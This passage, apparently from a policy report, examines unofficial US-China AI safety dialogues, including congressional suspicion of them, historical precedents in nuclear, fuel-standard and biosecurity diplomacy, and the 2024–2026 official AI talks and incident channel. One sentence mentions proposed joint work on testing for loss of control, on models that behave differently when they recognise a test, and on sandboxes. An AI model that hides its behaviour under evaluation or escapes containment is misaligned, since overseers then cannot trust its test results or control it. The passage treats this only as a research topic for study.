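- On 4 June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter asking the administration to investigate. It claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence, according to Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*.
- On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for a full investigation.
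- On 21 July six House members asked the department whether any group that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent.
- In September Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, who chair two House committees, urged the tax authority to investigate non-profits, as Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, reported.

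None of these letters is mainly about AI safety dialogues, but the suspicion already extends to those dialogues. Lyman told WIRED that the research began after Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of existential risk from AI on 29 April 2026. Two of the four speakers were Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, who has signed three IDAIS statements. Lyman called the event "such an obvious psyop" (psychological operation). Bessent had complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals" to tell the United States how to regulate AI, according to Domino Theory's *Report alleges Chinese influence behind the AI data center pushback*. In a letter, Cotton (2026) called two of the speakers "Chinese government affiliates" and described Tsinghua, where Xue works, as a crown jewel of China's effort to merge military and civilian technology.

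This criticism is partly fair, because Xue advises the Chinese cabinet, both men appear often in state media, and neither is likely to criticise the Party on a stage in Washington. An audience should know who they are. But Lyman overstates the case against Xue. The study claims that Xue criticised American chip controls on Chinese state television less than three months before the panel, and then took the same position there. By the study's own dates, the interview took place 14 months before the panel. The study reports Xue saying at the panel that the idea of an AI race is "an inaccurate narrative" and that the two countries need "safe zones" for cooperation, but neither remark is about chips.

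Supporters of engagement can answer suspicions of hidden influence with disclosure. If a dialogue publishes its funders, participants and conclusions, investigators have little left to uncover, although the Chatham House Rule keeps the conversation itself private. Supporters also have little basis for calling all such scrutiny paranoid. They want Chinese officials to tolerate foreign foundations that try to change Chinese policy, so it would be inconsistent to object when Americans ask who pays for Chinese views to reach Congress.

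Rep. Gooden's letter, with its question about foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026), could affect safety groups even if nobody investigates a dialogue. An American non-profit that wants a pause in building data centres and also invites Chinese scientists to meetings now has a reason to drop one of the two. But some members of Congress still support talks. On 24 September the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, urged Trump to coordinate with China on testing AI and reporting incidents, and to set clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Six days earlier, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2026) had announced a similar appeal, in which Representatives Meeks, Bera and Jacobs led 26 Democrats.

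### Do safety funders feed hostility to China?

Critics on the left accuse the same movement of the opposite fault. In a 2024 article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, Jacob Davis argued that think tanks close to effective altruism had pushed the Biden administration into economic hostility towards China. His main example was the October 2022 restrictions on chip exports. Senior White House officials who could shape those rules had come from CSET, a Georgetown centre funded by Open Philanthropy. Davis wrote that while there, they had spoken and written at length about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) had already called longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, "key players" in the decision to restrict exports.

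The careers and publications that Davis describes make some influence likely, but they don't show that the administration would have acted differently without it. Davis acknowledged that many commentators credited the controls to more conventional protectionists and opponents of China. Defenders of CSET add that its early research corrected exaggerated claims in Washington about how advanced Chinese AI was, which should have calmed the rivalry.

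Davis's wider point about funding has held up better. Open Philanthropy, which made some of the IDAIS grants, has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, and under that name it also paid for Remler's report on the threat from Chinese AI. The Center for a New American Security says it keeps full editorial control, and a foundation can reasonably want both better talks with China and better tests of Chinese models. But a Chinese official who looked up IDAIS's funders could decide that its organisers had ignored Guest and colleagues' advice to avoid funders with a strong national stance.

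In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips, and that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". These policies can be compatible. If controls lengthen the American lead, an American laboratory loses less by delaying a model for testing, and China may have more reason to negotiate. To Beijing, however, the combination looks like a request to accept a permanent disadvantage and help manage it. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

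Advocating chip controls therefore makes engagement harder, but it is unclear how much harder. Beijing might have rejected a slowdown anyway, since it wants AI to spread through the economy as fast as possible, and the essay's passages on chips may only have given it an easy reason to do so. The controls also have not ended unofficial dialogue, since the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai took place nearly three years after they began.

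Thorbecke recommends keeping safety talks separate from economic competition, so that neither side uses existential risks as bargaining chips. Governments may find that difficult, but a private organiser can do some of it by keeping export controls off the agenda and choosing speakers who haven't campaigned for them. A funder that supports both export controls and safety dialogues could leave the dialogues to another foundation.

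## What do earlier outside efforts to change Chinese policy show?

People disagreed about whether contact with Chinese experts was wise before AI became an issue. American physicists were discussing arms control with the designers of China's nuclear weapons by 1988, and an American foundation has paid for research on Chinese energy policy since 1999. In 2021, Chinese and American biosecurity experts finished a code of conduct for biologists. China's official position changed after the first two efforts, and China adopted the code of conduct as its own diplomatic initiative. It is much less certain how much of this the outsiders caused.

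### How American physicists reached China's weapons designers

The earliest contacts came through Pugwash, a series of conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Zhou Peiyuan, a Chinese physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, attended several in the 1950s and one in Moscow in 1960. In Moscow he met Jerome Wiesner, who later became President Kennedy's science adviser. The two met again when Wiesner visited China in 1974, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019). These meetings did not win over the people building China's bomb. In 1963 Zhu Guangya, the project's technical leader, called the new partial test ban a "big scam" in a report for the premier.

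Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, got further because he had something China wanted. He was the government's official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing, and he also chaired the arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. After he described his committee, they first asked who funded it, and he said that its whole budget came from private foundations and the academy's general funds.

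Zhu stayed away from the meeting, but T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate who had known him since they were students, arranged a lunch for the three of them the next day. Zhu then obtained permission for further talks from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. During the first formal session that October, the Chinese participants reported to him every night, and he suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. In 1991 China set up a permanent counterpart to the American committee, with Zhu as chairman. All its members were government employees, and Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms-control research.

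Some other Chinese groups did accept foreign money. The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Invests in China* reports $10.8 million in funding for China-related projects in conservation, human rights and security, of which $2.6 million went directly to Chinese organisations. The foundation also worked with what it called a small but growing community of Chinese scientists interested in arms control.

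That community is the best-supported result of the talks. Zhu helped make arms-control physics a branch of applied physics in China and started training students in it. Gill and Medeiros note in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that his assistant, Zou Yunhua, attended the 1988 meetings and later served in the Chinese delegation that negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. She also worked with Panofsky at Stanford. Her career is the clearest link between the scientists' talks and an official negotiation, although she was already a defence analyst when the talks began.

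### Why did China sign the test ban?

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the test ban in 1996. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade Beijing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty by showing that "peaceful" nuclear explosions for engineering were not worth their cost. Richard Garwin, another member of his committee, counted China's signature on the test ban among the talks' achievements. *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control* also claims that discussions between Chinese and Americans had a concrete effect, and cites China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence. But that decision alone doesn't show that the discussions influenced it.

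He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had defended peaceful nuclear explosions against Panofsky, changed his mind but insisted he had worked out for himself that they would cause unacceptable pollution. The timing also casts doubt on Panofsky's influence, because Medeiros (2001) lists peaceful explosions among the issues still dividing China and the United States when the test-ban negotiations began in 1994. Wang, whose history is sympathetic to the scientists, concedes that closed Chinese archives make their influence hard to measure.

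Gill and Medeiros give more weight to diplomatic pressure. Japan suspended grants to China over a nuclear test in May 1995, and Central Asian governments near the test site protested. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. China's Foreign Ministry argued that the country's image as a responsible power was at stake, while the military and the weapons scientists said China was "not technically ready" to stop. The leadership sided with the ministry, but only after allowing six tests in 25 months, more than twice the usual pace.

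A conversation in March 1994 supports this account. Du Xiangwan, a senior official at China's nuclear weapons academy, told Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests. Hecker recalls the exchange in his memoir of the period (Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*).

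Gill and Medeiros infer that Chinese leaders had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier. If so, the academy's talks began early enough to have mattered. The talks probably taught Chinese experts what a ban would involve, but outside pressure and the completion of the tests probably did more to settle the decision. Chinese scientists also used their understanding of arms control to prepare for the ban. Wang reports that when the United States proposed a ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded their government to speed up testing, partly to perfect smaller warheads.

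### The laboratory exchanges and the spying charges

Hecker also wanted the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together directly, mainly because he worried about how well China guarded its nuclear material. The US government approved a programme in July 1994. The Americans who ran it disagree about who deserves credit for starting it. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, traces it to a request from a State Department official, while Hecker says it grew out of more than a decade of visits between scientists.

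American agencies limited the programme to a few subjects, such as protecting nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying treaties. The programme held five large workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 it demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

The following year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A separate government panel agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought it more likely that China had used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the charges of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchanges, adds that elaborate controls had protected secret information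 from the start. The programme ended anyway, as American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact and China cut its ties with the American laboratories.

The accusations also hurt the Chinese participants, because many people in China believed them and concluded that the country's celebrated weapons scientists owed their success to theft. Beijing would resume the exchanges only if Washington stated in writing that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in the George W. Bush administration would call it legal but refused to call it beneficial, so the programme never resumed. The Chinese weapons laboratories kept working with Russian ones, mostly on weapons-related science, and there was little sign that this work addressed the security problems that had concerned the Americans.

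Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. Hecker writes that his Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to prepare for it before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The two countries then improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. But Hecker also writes that a leading Chinese weapons scientist raised the danger to the Olympics with him in January 2004, when these discussions began. The Games may have done as much as the workshops to change his colleagues' views.

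In 2004, American and Chinese think tanks began Track 1.5 talks on nuclear strategy, which officials and serving officers attended in a private capacity. A US defence agency paid for almost everything, according to Pacific Forum (2024), which ran the talks for most of the next 15 years. The agency spent about $5 million over that period, roughly three times the recorded grants for the IDAIS meetings. It stopped funding the talks in 2019 because fewer Chinese people were taking part and China would not agree to official talks, according to CGSR, a research centre at an American weapons laboratory. Brad Roberts of CGSR concluded that such talks had improved mutual understanding but brought no sustained change in policy.

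### Fuel standards with a foundation's help

Energy Foundation China makes grants for research on energy and climate policy. Its clearest claim of influence concerns limits on how much fuel cars use. China's first limits, which took effect in 2005 and 2008, applied to each model separately. A carmaker could therefore meet every limit and still raise the average fuel use of the cars it sold by selling more large ones. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 6 litres per 100 kilometres for small cars and 10 for large ones. If every car uses the maximum allowed, a company's average is 6.4 litres when one in ten of the cars it sells is large, and 7.6 litres when four in ten are.

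According to Energy Foundation China's *25th Anniversary Stories* (2024), the foundation supported research that led to a proposal for limits on each company's average fuel consumption, which the Chinese authorities then adopted. The foundation worked through Chinese experts. In *China Passenger Vehicle Fuel Consumption Development Annual Report* (2014), Kang, Ye and colleagues thank it for funding their work at a research centre in Beijing. A foundation employee also co-wrote a paper on saving energy in cars with staff at China's institute for car standards (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2015).

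The claim is credible because it names a particular provision and the foundation had access to people who work on standards. However, it comes from the foundation's own anniversary publication, and China had good reasons to act anyway. Oil imports were rising fast, and the government wanted foreign carmakers to bring in more efficient technology and Chinese carmakers to catch up. China's early standards were already the third strictest in the world, according to *China's Fuel Economy Standards for Passenger Vehicles*. The United States had regulated fleet averages since the 1970s, so Chinese drafters could have learned of the approach without a grant. The foundation may have made the change happen sooner or improved its details.

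Rules on exhaust pollution went less smoothly. Zhang reported in *US car fumes* that China was struggling to enforce its existing limits and had repeatedly postponed stricter ones. Foreign expertise was available both for limiting exhaust pollution and for cutting fuel use, but cutting fuel use also reduced oil imports.

The foundation has continued to work in China under the overseas NGO law. It registered its Beijing office with the police, and its official sponsor is the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner. This gives the foundation a legal way to fund Chinese research and a connection to one of the most powerful bodies in energy policy, but it also makes the foundation dependent on the approval of a government it hopes to influence.

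That connection looks suspicious to some in Washington. Republicans in Congress, including Senator Ted Cruz at a hearing in June 2025, have accused the foundation of serving Beijing's interests through its grants to American climate groups. A foundation that funded AI safety research in China and advocacy in the United States could expect the same accusation.

### A code of conduct for biologists

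The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are ten voluntary principles meant to stop scientists from misusing biology or letting others misuse it. Universities and governments can use them to write or improve their own codes, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* explains.

The initiative was Chinese, although the centre is American and helped write the final text. Tianjin University says the Chinese government proposed a model code in 2015. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a version drafted at the university to a conference of the countries that have signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Johns Hopkins then joined the university and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, to turn the code into the 2021 guidelines. They consulted scientists and governance experts from more than 20 countries and kept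 in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*.

The Chinese government quickly made the guidelines part of its diplomacy. In September 2021 its ambassador to the United Nations sent them to the secretary-general "upon instructions from my Government" (United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021)). The journalist Amber Wang linked China's promotion of the guidelines in Geneva to its wish for a bigger role in governing biosecurity, at a time of tension with the United States over the origins of COVID-19.

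There is little evidence that the guidelines changed rules inside China. They cannot explain the country's main biosecurity law, which took effect in April 2021, about three months before the final text of the guidelines was ready. Johns Hopkins probably helped most by making a Chinese proposal acceptable abroad. Influencing an international text is a real achievement, but a funder who wanted safer Chinese laboratories would still need to find out whether any had changed their practices.

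### Which conditions does AI share?

The table compares the cases with AI safety. The entries on AI are judgements based on how China makes rules and what Chinese developers want.

| | Test ban | Fuel standards | Tianjin Guidelines | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic demand | Scientists wanted to know which limits were coming; diplomats cared about China's image | Strong, because of oil imports and industrial policy | Strong for a diplomatic initiative, unclear for domestic rules | Real, but weaker than the demand for growth and control of content |
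| Official sponsorship | Central Military Commission | State economic planner | Foreign Ministry | Several agencies and standards bodies, with no single sponsor |
| Commercial stakes | Low | High, but partly in favour of the rules | Low | High, and often against delay |
| Time | Eight years from first meeting to signature | Several years from the first standard to fleet limits | Six years from proposal to final text | Models change within months |

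Several conditions that helped earlier efforts also exist in AI. Senior Chinese scientists have foreign colleagues they trust, and some of these Chinese scientists advise the government. Loss of control and biological misuse already appear in official documents. Standards committees also need technical material, as the drafters of fuel standards did.

Commercial interests are a bigger obstacle to AI safety rules than they were in the earlier cases. China's weapons designers worked for the state and had no customers to lose, and fuel standards served an industrial policy. A rule that delays a new AI model costs its developer money and works against the government's plan to spread AI through the economy. Rules with a commercial benefit, such as tests that help a Chinese company sell its models to cautious foreign buyers, would be more like the fuel standards.

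Panofsky's method is also hard to copy. He earned trust by helping China build a scientific instrument, and his physics lectures there were valuable because the country was far behind. The closest equivalent in AI would be helping Chinese laboratories build better models. American export rules restrict this, and many safety advocates would refuse to do it. Helping to test models would be more acceptable, but Chinese developers want that help less.

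More fundamentally, the test ban may be a misleading model for AI. China stopped testing after its scientists had done most of what they needed, and other countries could detect a large underground explosion from abroad. AI developers have no comparable finishing point, and nobody can tell from a distance what a company is training. If the precedent holds, Beijing will accept limits on frontier models more readily once it believes it has caught up.

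Foundations and other private organisers can explain why a promise would be sensible, but only governments can offer incentives such as trade agreements in return. In 1997 China promised the United States that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, while the United States offered to put a dormant agreement on nuclear trade into effect. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that the main incentive was better relations with the United States.

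Among the conditions for success, AI safety efforts most clearly lack time. The earlier successful efforts took years, and the nuclear talks resumed after a break that followed the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. AI safety advocates can build on the work of Chinese scientists, who have written about catastrophic risk since at least 2021. But an eight-year effort starting now would not produce its first rule until 2034.

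Finally, outsiders cannot control what China does with the skills they help it acquire. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out that China built its export controls in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical help. China has since used those controls to threaten to withhold rare earths from the United States. Hecker thinks that Chinese weapons scientists learned less from American secrets than from seeing how American laboratories organise research. AI safety organisers who screen their meetings for technical leaks should therefore also consider what visitors learn about running a good laboratory.

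### The efforts nobody wrote about

These cases are well known partly because something came of them. Historians write about talks that preceded a treaty, and foundations celebrate grants that preceded a new standard, but few people write about workshops that changed nothing. The $5 million nuclear dialogue is a useful exception, because its organisers reviewed it after its funding ended.

To estimate the value of a grant, a funder needs to know the probability of success. The precedents aren't enough to calculate it, because nobody has a full list of outsiders' serious attempts to change Chinese policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders made 40 such attempts and three succeeded. The success rate would be 7.5%, but someone who read only about the three successes would think the method nearly always worked.

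Secrecy may cause the opposite error by keeping some successes out of the record. Panofsky's committee published no reports of its meetings, and a Chinese official who took an idea from an American had little reason to admit it. Funders of AI safety work could reduce both problems by writing down, before a project starts, which Chinese rule or practice they hope to change and by when, and publishing the result even if nothing changed.

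## Do unofficial contacts feed into talks between governments?

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI in private for four years before their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run this dialogue, which is the best test of whether unofficial talks on AI influence official ones. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts say they had already agreed on this principle in their own talks.

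### From Bletchley to Lima

In 2023 the British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for a global approach to AI's opportunities and risks. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, calls the invitation politically difficult but correct, and attributes it to Britain's view that countries could not address catastrophic risks without China. The first IDAIS meeting had just taken place near Oxford, but Singer does not credit it or any other unofficial dialogue with the invitation.

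Later that month Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to start official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House and takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast, because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that by September 2026 the two governments had gone more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

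Biden and Xi themselves returned to the subject in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement. It also left both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both are doing so, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

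### What the three summits of 2026 produced

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

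When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, hold another exchange by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The leaders' third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted an hour. The most detailed account of what they agreed on AI comes from an interview Bessent gave the next day, covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account.

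| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans should always be involved in military decisions, and AI should not take major military action on its own | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

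The September texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in vocabulary. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". A reader who took "super intelligence" in its usual sense might think the channel did not cover today's models.

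Omissions in both texts are a bigger problem. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The September agreement also has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other) rather than arms control.

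The two accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. Xi's remark about human control, as Xinhua reported it, did not mention the military. Bessent also spoke loosely, first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles makes military decisions, but it may not take any action that either government would call major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

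There is less evidence for another reported result. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reported on the day of the summit that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but did not list any. Xinhua did not mention guardrails in its account, and Reuters did not report Bessent mentioning them. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new ones. The leaders may have used the phrase in Shenzhen, but there is no public text to hold either government to.

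It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a round. A caption to a commentary published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), still described the round as scheduled for that month. No result had become public by early December. The governments may have counted conversations in Shenzhen as the November exchange or missed their own deadline.

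### What the Brookings-Tsinghua experts proposed

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the first rounds. The experts met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation helped organise these meetings and later paid for the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

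Participants and their institutions published proposals along the way:

- In December 2020, after three rounds on military AI, Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, urged the two countries to develop common norms.
- In January 2024 Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended that official talks begin with human control of nuclear decisions. It also proposed sharing information about AI accidents and near misses.
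- In April 2024, a month before Geneva, Hass and Colin Kahl published points of consensus from the dialogue.
- In August 2024 the two teams published their glossary of AI terms.
- In September 2026, about two weeks before the Washington summit, two participants proposed limits on AI in cyberattacks and nuclear command.

The 2026 proposals are the most specific. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise an attack caused by a malfunction could look like one the rival government had ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted the two countries to rule out letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems, opening a military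 hotline for AI incidents, and agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the same words for different degrees of automation. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when Reuters reported them.

The public record contains only one clear attempt to pass the experts' ideas to officials. Hass wrote in April 2024 that he and Kahl had summarised the consensus "to support planning" for the official talks, according to posts collected by Afternoon Tea For You (2024). He did not name an official who used it. On the Chinese side, Fu Ying was well placed to brief former colleagues, but there is no public account of what she told them.

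Ideas may also have travelled the other way, from government into the unofficial dialogue. Kahl had been head of policy at the Pentagon until the summer of 2023, so he already knew what the Biden administration wanted. When a former official joins an unofficial dialogue, later agreement between the dialogue and the government may show only that the participants adopted the government's position.

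### Did the dialogue lead to the nuclear statement?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the strongest claim, crediting five years of these discussions with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement. A speaker at a Brookings event two months after Lima was more cautious, saying that the experts had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that the presidents had then endorsed the principle (Brookings 2025). Both claims come from Brookings, which runs the dialogue. Reuters also said the experts' work helped inform official discussions, but gave no example of an official using it.

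Washington, at least, had its own reasons for the policy. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that the Biden administration was already pushing for global norms on military AI in November 2023. A month before Lima, the administration barred the use of AI to get around the safeguards on nuclear launches. If the dialogue had an effect, it was therefore mainly on China's willingness to make the same promise in public.

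Breaking Defense also reported that by November 2023 China was showing signs of accepting limits on AI in nuclear command. The experts had been meeting for four years by then and might have helped to produce that openness, but ordinary diplomacy could have produced it too. Xi also had little to lose by agreeing in Lima, since China did not have to reveal or give up anything.

The wording of the Lima statement does not show whether the principle of human control came from the experts. The principle was part of their work, but anyone worried about machines launching nuclear weapons could come up with it without the experts' 14 meetings. The case for influence would be much stronger if the governments had adopted one of the experts' more unusual ideas, such as a shared definition of human control. So far, the published commitments from Lima, Washington and Shenzhen leave the term undefined.

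The dialogue probably made the Lima statement somewhat easier to agree on, by showing officials in advance that Chinese specialists would accept it. No public evidence shows that the leaders would have failed to agree without the dialogue.

### Why the governments resumed talks in 2026

The experts kept meeting while official talks were suspended, so their dialogue cannot by itself explain why the governments resumed talks in 2026. The experts could have supplied ideas once the leaders wanted to talk.

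Trump and Xi both had political reasons to show that relations were going well. A Straits Times report, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), describes the November meeting as a chance for Xi to show that China could keep working with Washington while hosting a regional summit. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, particularly in farming states, where a deal on agricultural trade could help him. By agreeing to an AI dialogue, each leader gained another achievement to announce and gave up little.

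Trade probably mattered even more. The first AI session was part of trade consultations, and Bessent promoted the incident channel while negotiating over tariffs. The September summit also extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027 and continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. The link to trade gave AI a place on the leaders' agenda that it might not otherwise have had. It also means that a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI talks, whatever the experts advise.

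In 2024 the leaders' main statement on AI was about nuclear weapons, but in 2026 their governments set up a channel for accidents. AI incidents help explain the change. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, cited the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI as a reason to talk. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of risks such as out-of-control agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

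Two and a half years earlier, the Brookings roadmap had recommended sharing information about incidents, so the idea was available when officials needed it. Jiang's hotline proposal is a less likely source, because it appeared only days before American officials proposed their own channel. Jiang also wanted a hotline between the two militaries, whereas finance and trade officials negotiated the channel the governments announced.

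### What experts can add once officials meet

Unofficial dialogues lose some of their value when governments talk directly. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that an official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Private experts cannot give that permission. But officials rarely have time to work through a problem in detail. R. David Edelman, Hass's colleague in the dialogue, said governments rely on outsiders for long studies and can deny any connection with the results.

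Experts could supply the kind of detail the incident channel needs. Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, spoke to a core participant in the unofficial talks and to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed using the next round to define a "major risk" and decide which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they do not.

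Experts could write 20 hypothetical AI incidents, have each side classify them separately, and show officials where the answers differ. For example, if an AI agent built in one country breaks into a hospital network in the other but does no damage, one government may consider this a reportable incident and the other an ordinary hacking case. A Tsinghua expert has proposed something similar, joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

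Even a good definition won't help if nobody answers an alert. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says Chinese officers cannot speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. An automated cyber exchange could do its damage in minutes. Experts can demonstrate the problem in an exercise, but only the Chinese leadership can let more junior officials respond.

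Technical work may need different participants. Matt Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model. But China-US Focus criticises unofficial AI talks for drawing most of their participants from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or company representatives. People who can agree on wording about nuclear launches may lack the expertise to assess a sandbox. Chinese limits on travel by AI engineers make it harder to invite people who have it.

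Experts also disagree about whether nuclear weapons are still the best subject for talks. In November 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania announced a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreement may be easier on this subject than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed extending the Lima principle to other nuclear powers. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He would start with standards and guidelines.

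### How Trump's rejection of global rules changes Chinese incentives

The Trump administration rejects global rules for AI, and Trump has justified his reluctance to add guardrails as a way to preserve American leadership. This weakens one of the main arguments foreign advocates can make in Beijing. A Chinese rule that delays a dangerous model still protects people in China, but Chinese officials cannot expect it to bring a matching delay in the United States. Officials who already worry about falling behind therefore have less reason to accept the delay.

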